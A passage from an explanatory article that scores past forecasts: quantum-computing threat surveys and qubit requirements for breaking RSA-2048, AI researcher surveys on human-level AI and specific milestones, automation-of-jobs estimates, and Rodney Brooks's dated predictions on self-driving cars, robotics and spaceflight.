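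The survey averages the answers in two ways. The low reading gives each answer the lowest probability it could mean and the high reading the highest, so "about 50%" counts as 30% in one and 70% in the other. In 2024, 32 experts answered the ten-year question. Fifteen put the chance below 5%, seven chose "unlikely", five "about 50%" and five "likely" or higher. The average was 19% on the low reading and 34% on the high one, but few experts held a view close to the average.

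Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) puts the high reading for 2023 at 31%. The 2022 figures come from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022), and the newest are in Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which the institute published in March 2026.

| Edition | Experts | Chance within ten years, low to high | Chance by the end of 2037, low reading |
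|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% | 31% |
| 2023 | 37 | High reading 31% | – |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 31% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 36% |

The ten-year chance nearly tripled on the low reading, partly because "within ten years" meant 2032 in the first row and 2036 in the last. Even a panel that never changed its mind about the date would report a higher ten-year chance every year. The last column removes this effect by fixing the date at the end of 2037. Its 2022 figure is that edition's 15-year answer, and the later ones are straight-line estimates between the ten- and 15-year answers. The chance by that date barely moved between 2022 and 2024 and then rose by about five points.

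Another check is the year in which the low reading reaches 50%. The same kind of straight-line estimate gives 2041 for the 2022 edition, 2042 for the 2024 edition and 2041 for the latest one, so the expected date has barely moved. This is better than the planned start of the fusion project ITER, which receded by a year every year, but much less dramatic than the headline numbers.

The longer record is less steady. According to a review by the security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than the latest one does. The survey attributes the dip in 2022 and 2023 partly to tighter funding after the pandemic. Sevilla and Riedel report that in the 2019 survey half the experts thought a machine that breaks RSA-2048 was likely or very likely by 2035. In the latest edition, six of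 the 26 experts put the probability above 70% for roughly the same date.

Ivezic also warns that with only 26 experts, two or three people changing their answers could produce a large jump. But the latest rise in the high reading was 15 points, and one expert moving up one step raises the average by at most about 1.5 points (40 divided by 26), so at least ten experts would have had to move up a step. Changes in who answers are a bigger problem. If the six most skeptical experts of 2024 had dropped out and nobody else had changed an answer, the high reading would have risen from 34% to 42%. To allow for this, the survey also tracks the people who answer every year, but in 2024 there were only 14 of them.

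The survey also has a declared conflict of interest. Mosca is co-founder and chief executive of evolutionQ, which employs Piani and sells products and services that protect against quantum computers. That gives them a reason to make the threat sound urgent, and the 2024 report says many organisations may already face "an intolerable level of risk". But the report also includes the raw counts, so readers can redo the averages. Many of the experts also have an interest, since they depend on funding for quantum computing.

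Almost none of the survey can be scored yet. The five-year answers from 2022 can be scored at the end of 2027, and the first ten-year answers in 2029. Because 36 of the 40 experts put the five-year chance below 5% in 2022, a good score on those answers would be weak evidence of forecasting skill. The survey can already be compared with Mosca's own forecast of 50% by 2031. Straight-line estimates from the 2024 answers give only 11% to 22% by the end of 2031.

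Other forecasters also give much earlier dates than the panel. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, recalled that in 2023 he had given a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029 and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032. Giving two dates is sensible, because nobody could score a forecast about a machine that a government kept hidden. BeInCrypto reported that the forecasting platform Metaculus had moved its date for factoring "an RSA number" from 2052 to 2034, but that question covers a list of numbers, some far shorter than 2,048 bits. At the other extreme, someone offered a bet in a 2023 forum thread titled *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050*.

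### Extending the trend

Sevilla and Riedel tried to forecast from hardware data instead of opinions. They collected the size and error rate of quantum computers built up to 2020 and combined the two into one number, the "generalized logical qubit". It is an estimate of how many logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code, and it allows fractions for machines too small to support even one. For a machine with *N* physical qubits and an error rate of *p* for gates that act on two qubits, the number is

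*L* = *N* / (4*k* + 1)², where *k* = log(√10 · *p* / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01 / *p*)

The 0.01 is the threshold of the surface code, and 10⁻¹⁸ is the target logical error rate, or one error in a billion billion operations. *k* measures how large the code must be to reach that rate, and the squared term is the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit.

For 100 physical qubits with an error rate of 0.3%, the numerator of *k* is log₁₀(9.5 × 10¹⁵), or about 15.98, and the denominator is log₁₀(3.33), or about 0.523. This makes *k* about 30.6 and the squared term about 123², or 15,200. Each logical qubit therefore needs about 15,200 physical qubits, and *L* is 100/15,200, or about 0.007. At an error rate of 0.1%, each logical qubit needs about 4,000 physical qubits, so cutting the error rate by two-thirds helps about as much as building nearly four times as many qubits.

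They then fitted exponential trends to the record qubit counts and record error rates of superconducting machines and extended both. They treated one generalized logical qubit as proof-of-concept fault tolerance (computation that keeps its errors under control) and 4,100 as enough to break RSA-2048. To get a range, they repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

| Milestone | 5% of resamples earlier than | Median | 5% later than |
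|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generalized logical qubit | Early 2026 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| 4,100 generalized logical qubits | Mid-2039 | Early 2050 | Mid-2058 |

The paper describes its model as optimistic because it assumed that error rates would keep falling exponentially and ignored how hard it is to improve size and quality together. In a test that fitted the model to earlier data and predicted the following years, nine of ten results fell inside the 90% range. But the data were thin, with 11 records for the number of qubits and six for the error rate in a typical resample. Starting the data in 2014 instead of 2007 gave much earlier forecast dates.

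The first milestone can now be scored, but the score depends on what counts as fault tolerance. Willow had 105 qubits and an error rate of about 0.3%, nearly the same as the machine in the worked example, so it was equivalent to less than a hundredth of a generalized logical qubit. Yet it stored a logical qubit that lasted longer than the physical qubits it was made of. If that counts as a proof of concept, an event that Sevilla and Riedel gave a probability below 5% happened in 2024, and the Brier score is at least 0.90. If the test is one generalized logical qubit, the Brier score is 0.0025 or better, because superconducting machines were still far from that at the end of 2025. Even 1,121 qubits, the size of IBM's largest chip in 2023, would amount to only 0.28 generalized logical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%.

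The second reading is fairer, because the authors wrote the threshold down beforehand. But an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸ is a very strict threshold for a proof of concept, since it is the rate they thought a very long computation would need. A reader of the abstract, which mentions only "proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computation", would reasonably have expected nothing like Willow until 2026. The paper's conclusions also give the year as 2024 instead of 2026, apparently by mistake, and under that deadline even Willow would have come too late to count against the forecast.

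### The machine that had to be built got smaller

A forecast of when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048 depends on how good the machines become and how good they need to be. Sevilla and Riedel projected hardware progress but kept the requirement fixed at 4,100 logical qubits, or about 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%. That was reasonable in 2020, because *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) had estimated that 20 million noisy qubits would be enough on a flat grid where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours.

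In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google brought the estimate below one million qubits. His design used the same kind of grid and the same error rate, but it would take up to a week instead of eight hours. According to Jaques, the saving came from about five years of separate improvements to codes and algorithms that Gidney combined. Jaques estimates that this brought an attack closer by at least as much as building a 2,100-qubit machine of Willow's quality would have.

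The gap between existing and required machines shrank by a factor of about 40 between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 Google's best chip had 53 qubits and the estimated requirement was 20 million, a ratio of about 380,000. In 2025 the numbers were 105 and one million, a ratio of about 9,500. Better algorithms and error-correcting codes cut the requirement by a factor of 20, while the number of qubits on the chip only doubled. This count leaves out the lower error rates of the 2025 chips, but theory clearly accounted for much of the progress.

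In the trend model, a million qubits at an error rate of 0.1% are equivalent to about 250 generalized logical qubits. Lowering the target for breaking RSA-2048 from 4,100 to about 250 would move the model's median date from 2050 to about 2043, assuming steady growth between its two median dates and no change in the hardware forecast.

This mistake was avoidable, because estimates of the number of qubits required had been falling for years. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts them at about a billion in 2010 and a million in 2025, a halving about every 18 months. Bernstein's 2023 slides already listed ignoring advances in algorithms as a common mistake. Jaques admits that he made it too, expecting the requirement to stay roughly the same.

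The survey's experts may have already assumed that algorithms would improve. Several cited Gidney's result as important in the latest edition, yet the panel's expected date hardly changed. Or hardware progress may have disappointed them enough to offset the result. The published averages don't show which explanation is right.

### Estimates and machines in 2026

After Gidney's result, Jaques wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if the requirement fell to 100,000 qubits. He reasoned that factoring needs at least about 1,000 logical qubits and several million operations, which comes to roughly 240,000 physical qubits with the surface code. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* estimated about 100,000. This estimate doesn't refute his calculation, because it replaces the surface code with codes that pack many logical qubits into one block.

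| Published | Design | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting grid, surface code | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Superconducting grid, surface code | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| February 2026 | Superconducting, denser codes | About 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits, smallest version | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits, fast version | About 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

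The smaller estimates assume hardware that is harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, some of them far away, and that nobody has simulated its codes thoroughly. The largest experiment Jaques knew of with similar codes on a chip used 32 qubits. Its longest connections were 6.5 millimetres, and its logical qubits were worse than its physical ones. Pinnacle would need connections of about 35 millimetres if the qubits stayed the same size.

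The last two rows come from Londe (2026), *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. A cat qubit stores its state in a microwave oscillation, which makes bit flips extremely rare, so the code mostly has to fix phase flips and can be much smaller. A 2023 estimate for cat qubits was about 349,000 qubits, so the estimated requirement fell about fifteenfold in three years. But Londe assumes no bit flips during the computation, which means that a qubit must go about 100 years without one. If a qubit goes only an hour without one, the smallest version needs about 45,000 qubits.

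Most of these designs wouldn't meet the criterion in the Global Risk Institute's survey, which requires factoring RSA-2048 in less than 24 hours. A machine that took three days wouldn't count, though it would be a serious threat to anyone still using RSA-2048. The limit made sense in 2019, when the leading estimate was eight hours.

Actual machines are far smaller. On December 2, 2026, Quantinuum reported an error-corrected computation on its trapped-ion machine, Helios, in which an ordinary processor worked out the corrections fast enough for them to be used while the calculation ran. According to *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026), one of the codes encoded eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. In a separate test, the corrections cut the error from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. That is an impressive improvement, but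 it still means about one error every 140 layers, and breaking RSA-2048 takes more than a billion gates.

The result matters more for the kind of code it used. In spring 2026, Jaques had listed the hardware milestones he was waiting for, including a demonstration of a dense code on trapped ions or neutral atoms. Quantinuum's experiment appears to meet that milestone. He was also waiting for a logical qubit that lasts longer than a second.

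Jaques still calls himself a sceptic, though he says the 2026 papers "spooked" him. Gidney puts the chance of serious quantum attacks by 2030 at around 10%, and Jaques's figure is probably a little lower. Google has called for replacing vulnerable encryption by 2029, which Jaques thinks is reasonable given those odds.

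## Surveys of AI researchers

For their quantum survey, Mosca and Piani question a few dozen experts about an event that anyone could check. Surveys of AI researchers have reached far more people, but their main question is when machines will match humans at nearly everything, and the answers are much harder to score. In 2016 one group also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and enough time has passed to check many of those forecasts.

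### Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13

Some people feared human-level AI, while others dismissed it as science fiction. To find out what experts believed, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited four groups to take a survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, or ticked "never".

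| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
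| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall date of 2040 depends heavily on the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the replies. People who attend a conference on building general intelligence are more likely than most to think it is close. The other three groups gave dates between 2048 and 2050, so Müller and Bostrom's summary of "around 2040-2050" represents the replies better than 2040 alone.

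The median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were 2022 and 2075. The medians exclude the seven people who answered "never" for the 50% chance and the 28 who did so for the 90% chance. The year 2022 passed without such a machine, but this is very weak evidence of how accurate the respondents were, since the median forecast gave that outcome a 90% chance.

Müller and Bostrom warned that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them, and the date their own respondents gave was about 27 years ahead.

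### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015, to avoid favoring believers in advanced AI. They contacted 1,634 people in May and June 2016, offering payment and leaving the subject out of the invitation, and 352 (21%) replied.

Their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was harder to satisfy than Müller and Bostrom's because it required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

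Each respondent gave three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve gave a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance by 2025. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, published a fuller account, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which reports that respondents asked to name years gave a slightly earlier median of 40 years for a 50% chance.

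Individual forecasts varied widely around the average. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. Few seem to have known this, because more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

The sample wasn't perfectly representative either. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a random sample of people who hadn't replied, and had fewer citations. This probably didn't shift the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence much, since neither seniority nor citations predicted respondents' answers about it.

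### How far the expected date moved

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest version of the survey, run in October 2023, and compares its results with those from 2016 and 2022.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
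| 2019 | – | – | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |

The jump from 2040 to 2061 between the first two rows mostly reflects changes in the definition and in who answered. The 2019 survey, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, isn't quite comparable either. They asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, which is an easier target. They also reworded many other questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

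The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 used the same definition. The expected date moved one year earlier over the first six years, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered six publications and conferences instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

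Forecasts for narrower tasks barely changed in those 14 months. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had based their HLMI dates on their views of particular abilities, the two sets of forecasts should have moved more closely together. The HLMI date looks more like a general impression of how fast the field is moving, and ChatGPT changed that impression.

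Grace's group ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". The newest comparable figure comes from a different panel of AI experts, which the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The panel's definition of AGI was beating the top 10% of human experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. The date is three years later than the 2023 date for HLMI, even though the definition leaves out all physical work. The panel had different members and the question was worded differently, so the later date doesn't show that researchers as a group have become more cautious.

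### The 32 milestones

The 2016 survey's other forecasts were about specific tasks, such as beating the best players at a particular game. Each respondent got four tasks at random, so each task received only 24 to 52 answers. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make a machine do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to.

This is a weak form of capability milestone, since nobody has to have done the task. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task may be feasible without one.

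The table lists 12 of the tasks, plus truck driving, which came from a separate question about jobs. Each forecast is the median year in the 2017 paper.

| Task | Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Signed error, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | −1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2022 | Robots fold clothes, but demonstrations have mostly been slower than a person | At least +4 |
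| Beat the best StarCraft II players, given a video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best, and not from video | At least +4 |
| Translate about as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 | About −1 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 2024 | Done by early 2023 | About −1 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions | 2024 | No known demonstration | At least +2 |
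| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam that includes essays in 2023 | −3 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a human driver | 2027 | Driverless trucks have carried freight on a few motorway routes | Not yet due |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | A humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 | About −2 |
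| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | No known demonstration | Not yet due |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | No known case | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Done in 2025 | −25 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Done in 2026 | −33 |

For the Go forecast, researchers were asked when a program could beat a top player such as Lee Sedol after about as many games as Lee had played. Grace and colleagues put that number at 50,000, against perhaps 100 million for DeepMind's AlphaGo. People often misremember this as a forecast of AlphaGo's win over Lee, which happened two months before the survey opened. The paper's figure of 17.6 years combines answers in two formats. People who had to name a year gave a median of 8.5 years, which would make the milestone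 overdue, while those who answered in the other format gave much later dates.

StarCraft II and laundry folding show why feasibility is hard to judge. DeepMind stopped working on StarCraft after AlphaStar, and a large laboratory might well be able to complete the task within a year if it tried. The delay of at least four years may therefore partly reflect a loss of interest. That explanation is weaker for laundry, since several well-funded robotics companies are trying to sell robots that fold it.

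The robot in the running race, built by the phone maker Honor, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in a little over 50 minutes. At that pace it would run 5 km in about 12 minutes, which is also faster than any human has. But it ran on a prepared course, in its own lane and with a support team, so a strict judge could say it hasn't yet raced anyone through city streets.

The evidence is much stronger in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in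 eleven. Most of these were problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, which is a harder test than writing a typical journal article. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

The one gap is that people chose the problems, whereas the milestone included "generating the theorems to prove". A strict reader could therefore count the milestone as unmet, although a laboratory whose model can prove such theorems could very probably get it to propose some within a year.

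### Levermore's scoring

In February 2023 Patrick Levermore, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Levermore used the answers from people who had named years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and took the median year for each probability.

The survey was six and a half years old in February 2023. Because "feasible" meant that a laboratory could do the task within a year, he treated anything AI had publicly done by then as having been feasible a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks met this test, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

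Next he turned each set of three dates into one probability, the highest whose date had passed. For laundry the medians were 2 years for a 10% chance, 5.5 years for 50% and 10 years for 90%, so the forecast counted as 50%. Since no robot had done it, the squared error was 0.25. Writing Python code had medians of 3, 10 and 20 years, so that forecast counted as 10%. AI had done this task, so the squared error was 0.81. Over all 32 tasks, Levermore gives a Brier score of 0.21.

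Another copy of the post gives 0.19, but the correct figure is 0.21, the sum of the errors in his published table (6.80) divided by 32.

Levermore then tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Multiplying all their predicted timelines by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27 (0.26 in his summary), and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. A factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 for longer timelines and 0.24 for shorter ones. Recalculating from his table gives about 0.25, rather than 0.29, for timelines divided by 1.5, but the unshifted forecasts still score best. He concluded that the experts were "in general pretty accurate" and that people should be a little more suspicious of forecasts more than 1.5 times earlier or later than theirs.

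His caveats are substantial. He could count only what laboratories had made public, and some of his judgements were subjective. He also saw no clear reason why accurate forecasts for tasks a few years away should mean accurate forecasts for HLMI. He thought rounding the probabilities down had unfairly penalised the researchers, but it made little difference, since filling in the probabilities between the dates with straight lines gives a score of about 0.22.

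The researchers also scored only slightly better than they would have by giving every task the same well-chosen probability. A 29% chance for each, the average implied by the nine or so tasks they expected to be achieved, would have scored 0.22. Levermore tested whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first by shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random, and got 0.31. That was a single unlucky shuffle, but the average over all possible shuffles, about 0.27, is still worse than the researchers' score, so they did have some idea of the order.

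Most of the error, 4.86 of 6.80 points, came from six tasks that AI achieved although the researchers had given them only a 10% chance. Five of the six involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of open question and explaining a game-playing program's moves. Of the seven tasks given a 50% chance, the four that AI did not achieve were laundry and three video-game milestones.

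### Does the verdict hold in 2026?

Judging the forecasts by the large early surprises in the table would introduce the bias that Lehmann found, because the Putnam forecast, for 2050, can be scored now only because the event came early. The other half of the respondents provide a fairer test, since they gave the probability that each task would be feasible within ten years, and that deadline passed for every task in mid-2026.

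Nine of the 32 tasks ask for written text in known languages, for code or for mathematics.

| Task | Median chance of being feasible within ten years | Feasible by mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 50% | Yes |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 50% | Yes |
| Factual questions with short answers | 50% | Yes |
| Open-ended factual questions | 50% | Yes |
| Questions without a definite answer | 40% | Yes |
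| School history essay | 25% | Yes |
| Putnam competition | 5% | Yes |
| Publishable theorems | 5% | Yes, since OpenAI's model did it within the following year |
| Bestselling novel | 1% | Not shown |

By these medians, about three of the nine milestones should have been feasible by now, but eight were. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every milestone a 50% chance. Counting the theorem milestone as unmet, because people chose the problems, improves the score only to 0.31.

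The same respondents were too hopeful about physical work. They gave laundry a 55% chance and LEGO 57.5%, and neither seems to have happened. They gave the running robot 30%, and that arguably has happened. Three tasks are too few to score the forecasts usefully, but the contrast with text and mathematics is large. The respondents also missed on StarCraft, which they gave a 70% chance.

Levermore's verdict was reasonable for the total in 2023 because progress in language and slowness in games and robotics roughly cancelled out. His test of shifting every date failed to improve the score for the same reason, since a shift that improves the language forecasts worsens the laundry forecast. His advice to distrust estimates more than 1.5 times away from the experts' dates would have been badly wrong in mathematics, where the Putnam and theorem milestones came about 3.6 and 4.2 times sooner than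 the researchers' medians.

Researchers had corrected some of this by 2023, but not nearly enough. In that year's survey, they expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years (about 2045) and to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years (about 2050). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was found with AI in November 2026. Experts still disagreed in 2025 about when AI would solve such a problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

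Forecasters have made the same mistake outside mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI experts had expected too little. Much of what he checked was software, so his result is only weak evidence about robots.

### Frey and Osborne's estimate for jobs

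*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford academics Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. This was the most famous number about AI and work from the period. It wasn't a survey result, though the analysis started from researchers' opinions.

With the help of machine-learning researchers at a workshop, Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then took nine measures of what each job requires, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others, from a US government database. A statistical program learned how these measures related to the 70 labels and used the relationship to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk, and they employed 47% of American workers.

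Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs could be automated over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", so the period might end in 2023 or in 2033. They estimated what machines could do, as the AI survey did, and left out wages, regulation and whether employers would want the machines. Employment figures therefore can't show whether the estimate was right. If the number of accountants, whose jobs they gave a 94% probability of automation, holds up until 2033, the technology may have failed or employers may not have used it.

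Estimates of automation risk also depend on whether researchers assess whole occupations or individual tasks. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued in a 2016 paper for the OECD that automation replaces tasks and rarely whole occupations. Using data on what individual workers do, they estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to compare with events than their 47% figure. They gave truck drivers a 79% chance of being automatable and put mathematicians, software developers and writers at 5% or less, but AI has since come much closer to doing the work of those three occupations than to driving trucks. The 2016 respondents made the same mistake three years later, probably for a similar reason. Both groups treated work that requires long education as difficult for machines, and driving or folding laundry as routine.

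### Were the respondents poor forecasters?

Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, write in their paper that the respondents had no unusual skill at forecasting, as far as they know, and cite studies in which subject experts forecast badly. The answers differed so much that most must be far from the truth. Small changes in the question also changed the answers a great deal, which shouldn't happen if people have settled estimates in mind.

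In 2017 Grace and colleagues gave two reasons to hope that researchers' forecasts would be useful. Technical progress is often steady over long periods even when single breakthroughs are unpredictable, and researchers know the trends. The average of many noisy guesses also tends to be better than a typical guess. The milestones support the second argument up to a point, since the group's forecast for 2023 was within one of the correct number of tasks. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, and nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so the average did too.

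The record of these surveys is evidence against the common suspicion that people who work on AI exaggerate its prospects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions that such samples may contain too many optimists. Optimism might explain the laundry and LEGO forecasts, but it can't explain why machine-learning researchers gave AI only a 5% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years.

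It is also unclear whether better forecasters were available. Nobody put the 32 questions to a group with a proven forecasting record in 2016, and experienced forecasters who predicted in 2022 how AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad were also far too pessimistic. The respondents may have been held back less by a lack of general forecasting skill than by having no way to know that one method, training large models on text, would carry over from translation to essays, code and proofs. Their forecasts read as if each task would need its own research programme, which was how the field mostly worked in 2016.

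## Individuals whose predictions were scored in public

The survey researchers published medians, so readers can't tell which respondents made accurate predictions. A few forecasters published predictions under their own names, and they or their critics later scored those predictions.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who objects to calling Waymo's cars driverless, kept the most careful list of predictions. He used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), published on New Year's Day, forecast the progress of self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to score the forecasts every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

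### Brooks's rules and results

Each prediction has one or more labels. "No earlier than 2028" (NET 2028) means the event will not happen before 2028, "by 2021" means it will happen by the end of 2021, and "not in my lifetime" means it will not happen before 2050. Five events have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) counts a NET date as right if the event did not happen earlier and a BY date as right if it happened in time.

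In January 2025, Brooks (2025) added a mark he calls "hemming and hawing". He uses it when something seems to have happened much sooner than he predicted but, in his view, not in the way people had promised, usually because humans are still helping out of sight.

Brooks retired the prediction tables in late July 2026. He ruled on seven dates between 2026 and 2028 before they arrived, which left 19 undecided. He will return to each of those when it falls due. He is also tracking five newer predictions for the decade to 2036, which give no dates for particular events. One is that developers will have to surround large language models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in". It is hard to imagine an outcome that would clearly refute that prediction.

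The 2018 list has 53 dates, counting each one separately, and Brooks has judged 34 of them. The table sorts those 34 by his verdicts, based on his comments.

| Area | Decided | Right | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic | Hemming and hawing | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, including electric and flying ones | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Robotics and AI | 13 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
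| Spaceflight and hyperloop | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 34 | 29 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 19 |

By this count he was right 85% of the time. Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall.

### Why "no earlier than" is easy to get right

A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date, so it is still right if the event happens decades later or never. Of the 34 decided dates, 24 are NET dates, and Brooks marks 22 of those right.

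Brooks predicted that battery-electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than (NET) 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right, but NET 2020 would have been right too. Someone who expected 30% in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2060 could both have written NET 2027 and received the same score. As an estimate of when the share would reach 30%, 2027 was too early. Sales were doubling every four or five years when Brooks checked in January 2025, and at that pace the share would reach 30% in the early 2030s.

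Predictions that something will happen by a given year are riskier. Brooks has scored nine of these, including one dated with only a year, and marks six right. One of the six, that academics would be grumbling about the limits of deep learning by 2017, had already come true when he published it. Whether three others came true depends on what journalists were writing or on what counts as the next big idea in AI. The remaining two are about spaceflight. A private company took people on a suborbital flight by the end of 2018, and an American rocket put people into orbit by 2021. His other two spaceflight predictions of this kind were wrong. Boeing didn't join SpaceX in carrying people to orbit until 2024, two years after his date, and suborbital tourist flights are far from weekly.

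Even so, a NET prediction can be valuable if influential people are claiming the opposite. Brooks kept a slide of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Brooks's forecasts would have been a much better guide in 2018 than the executives' were.

### Which predictions held

Brooks's best forecasts were about how slowly machines would spread through the physical world. He predicted that driverless taxis would not serve ten major American cities before 2025, and Waymo reached ten in 2026. His prediction also required that people drive the same cars at other times, which hasn't happened. Without that condition, his date was only about a year early, closer than any carmaker's forecast. He also said that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. Waymo,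 in 15 cities at most, would have to more than triple that number in 2027 to prove him wrong.

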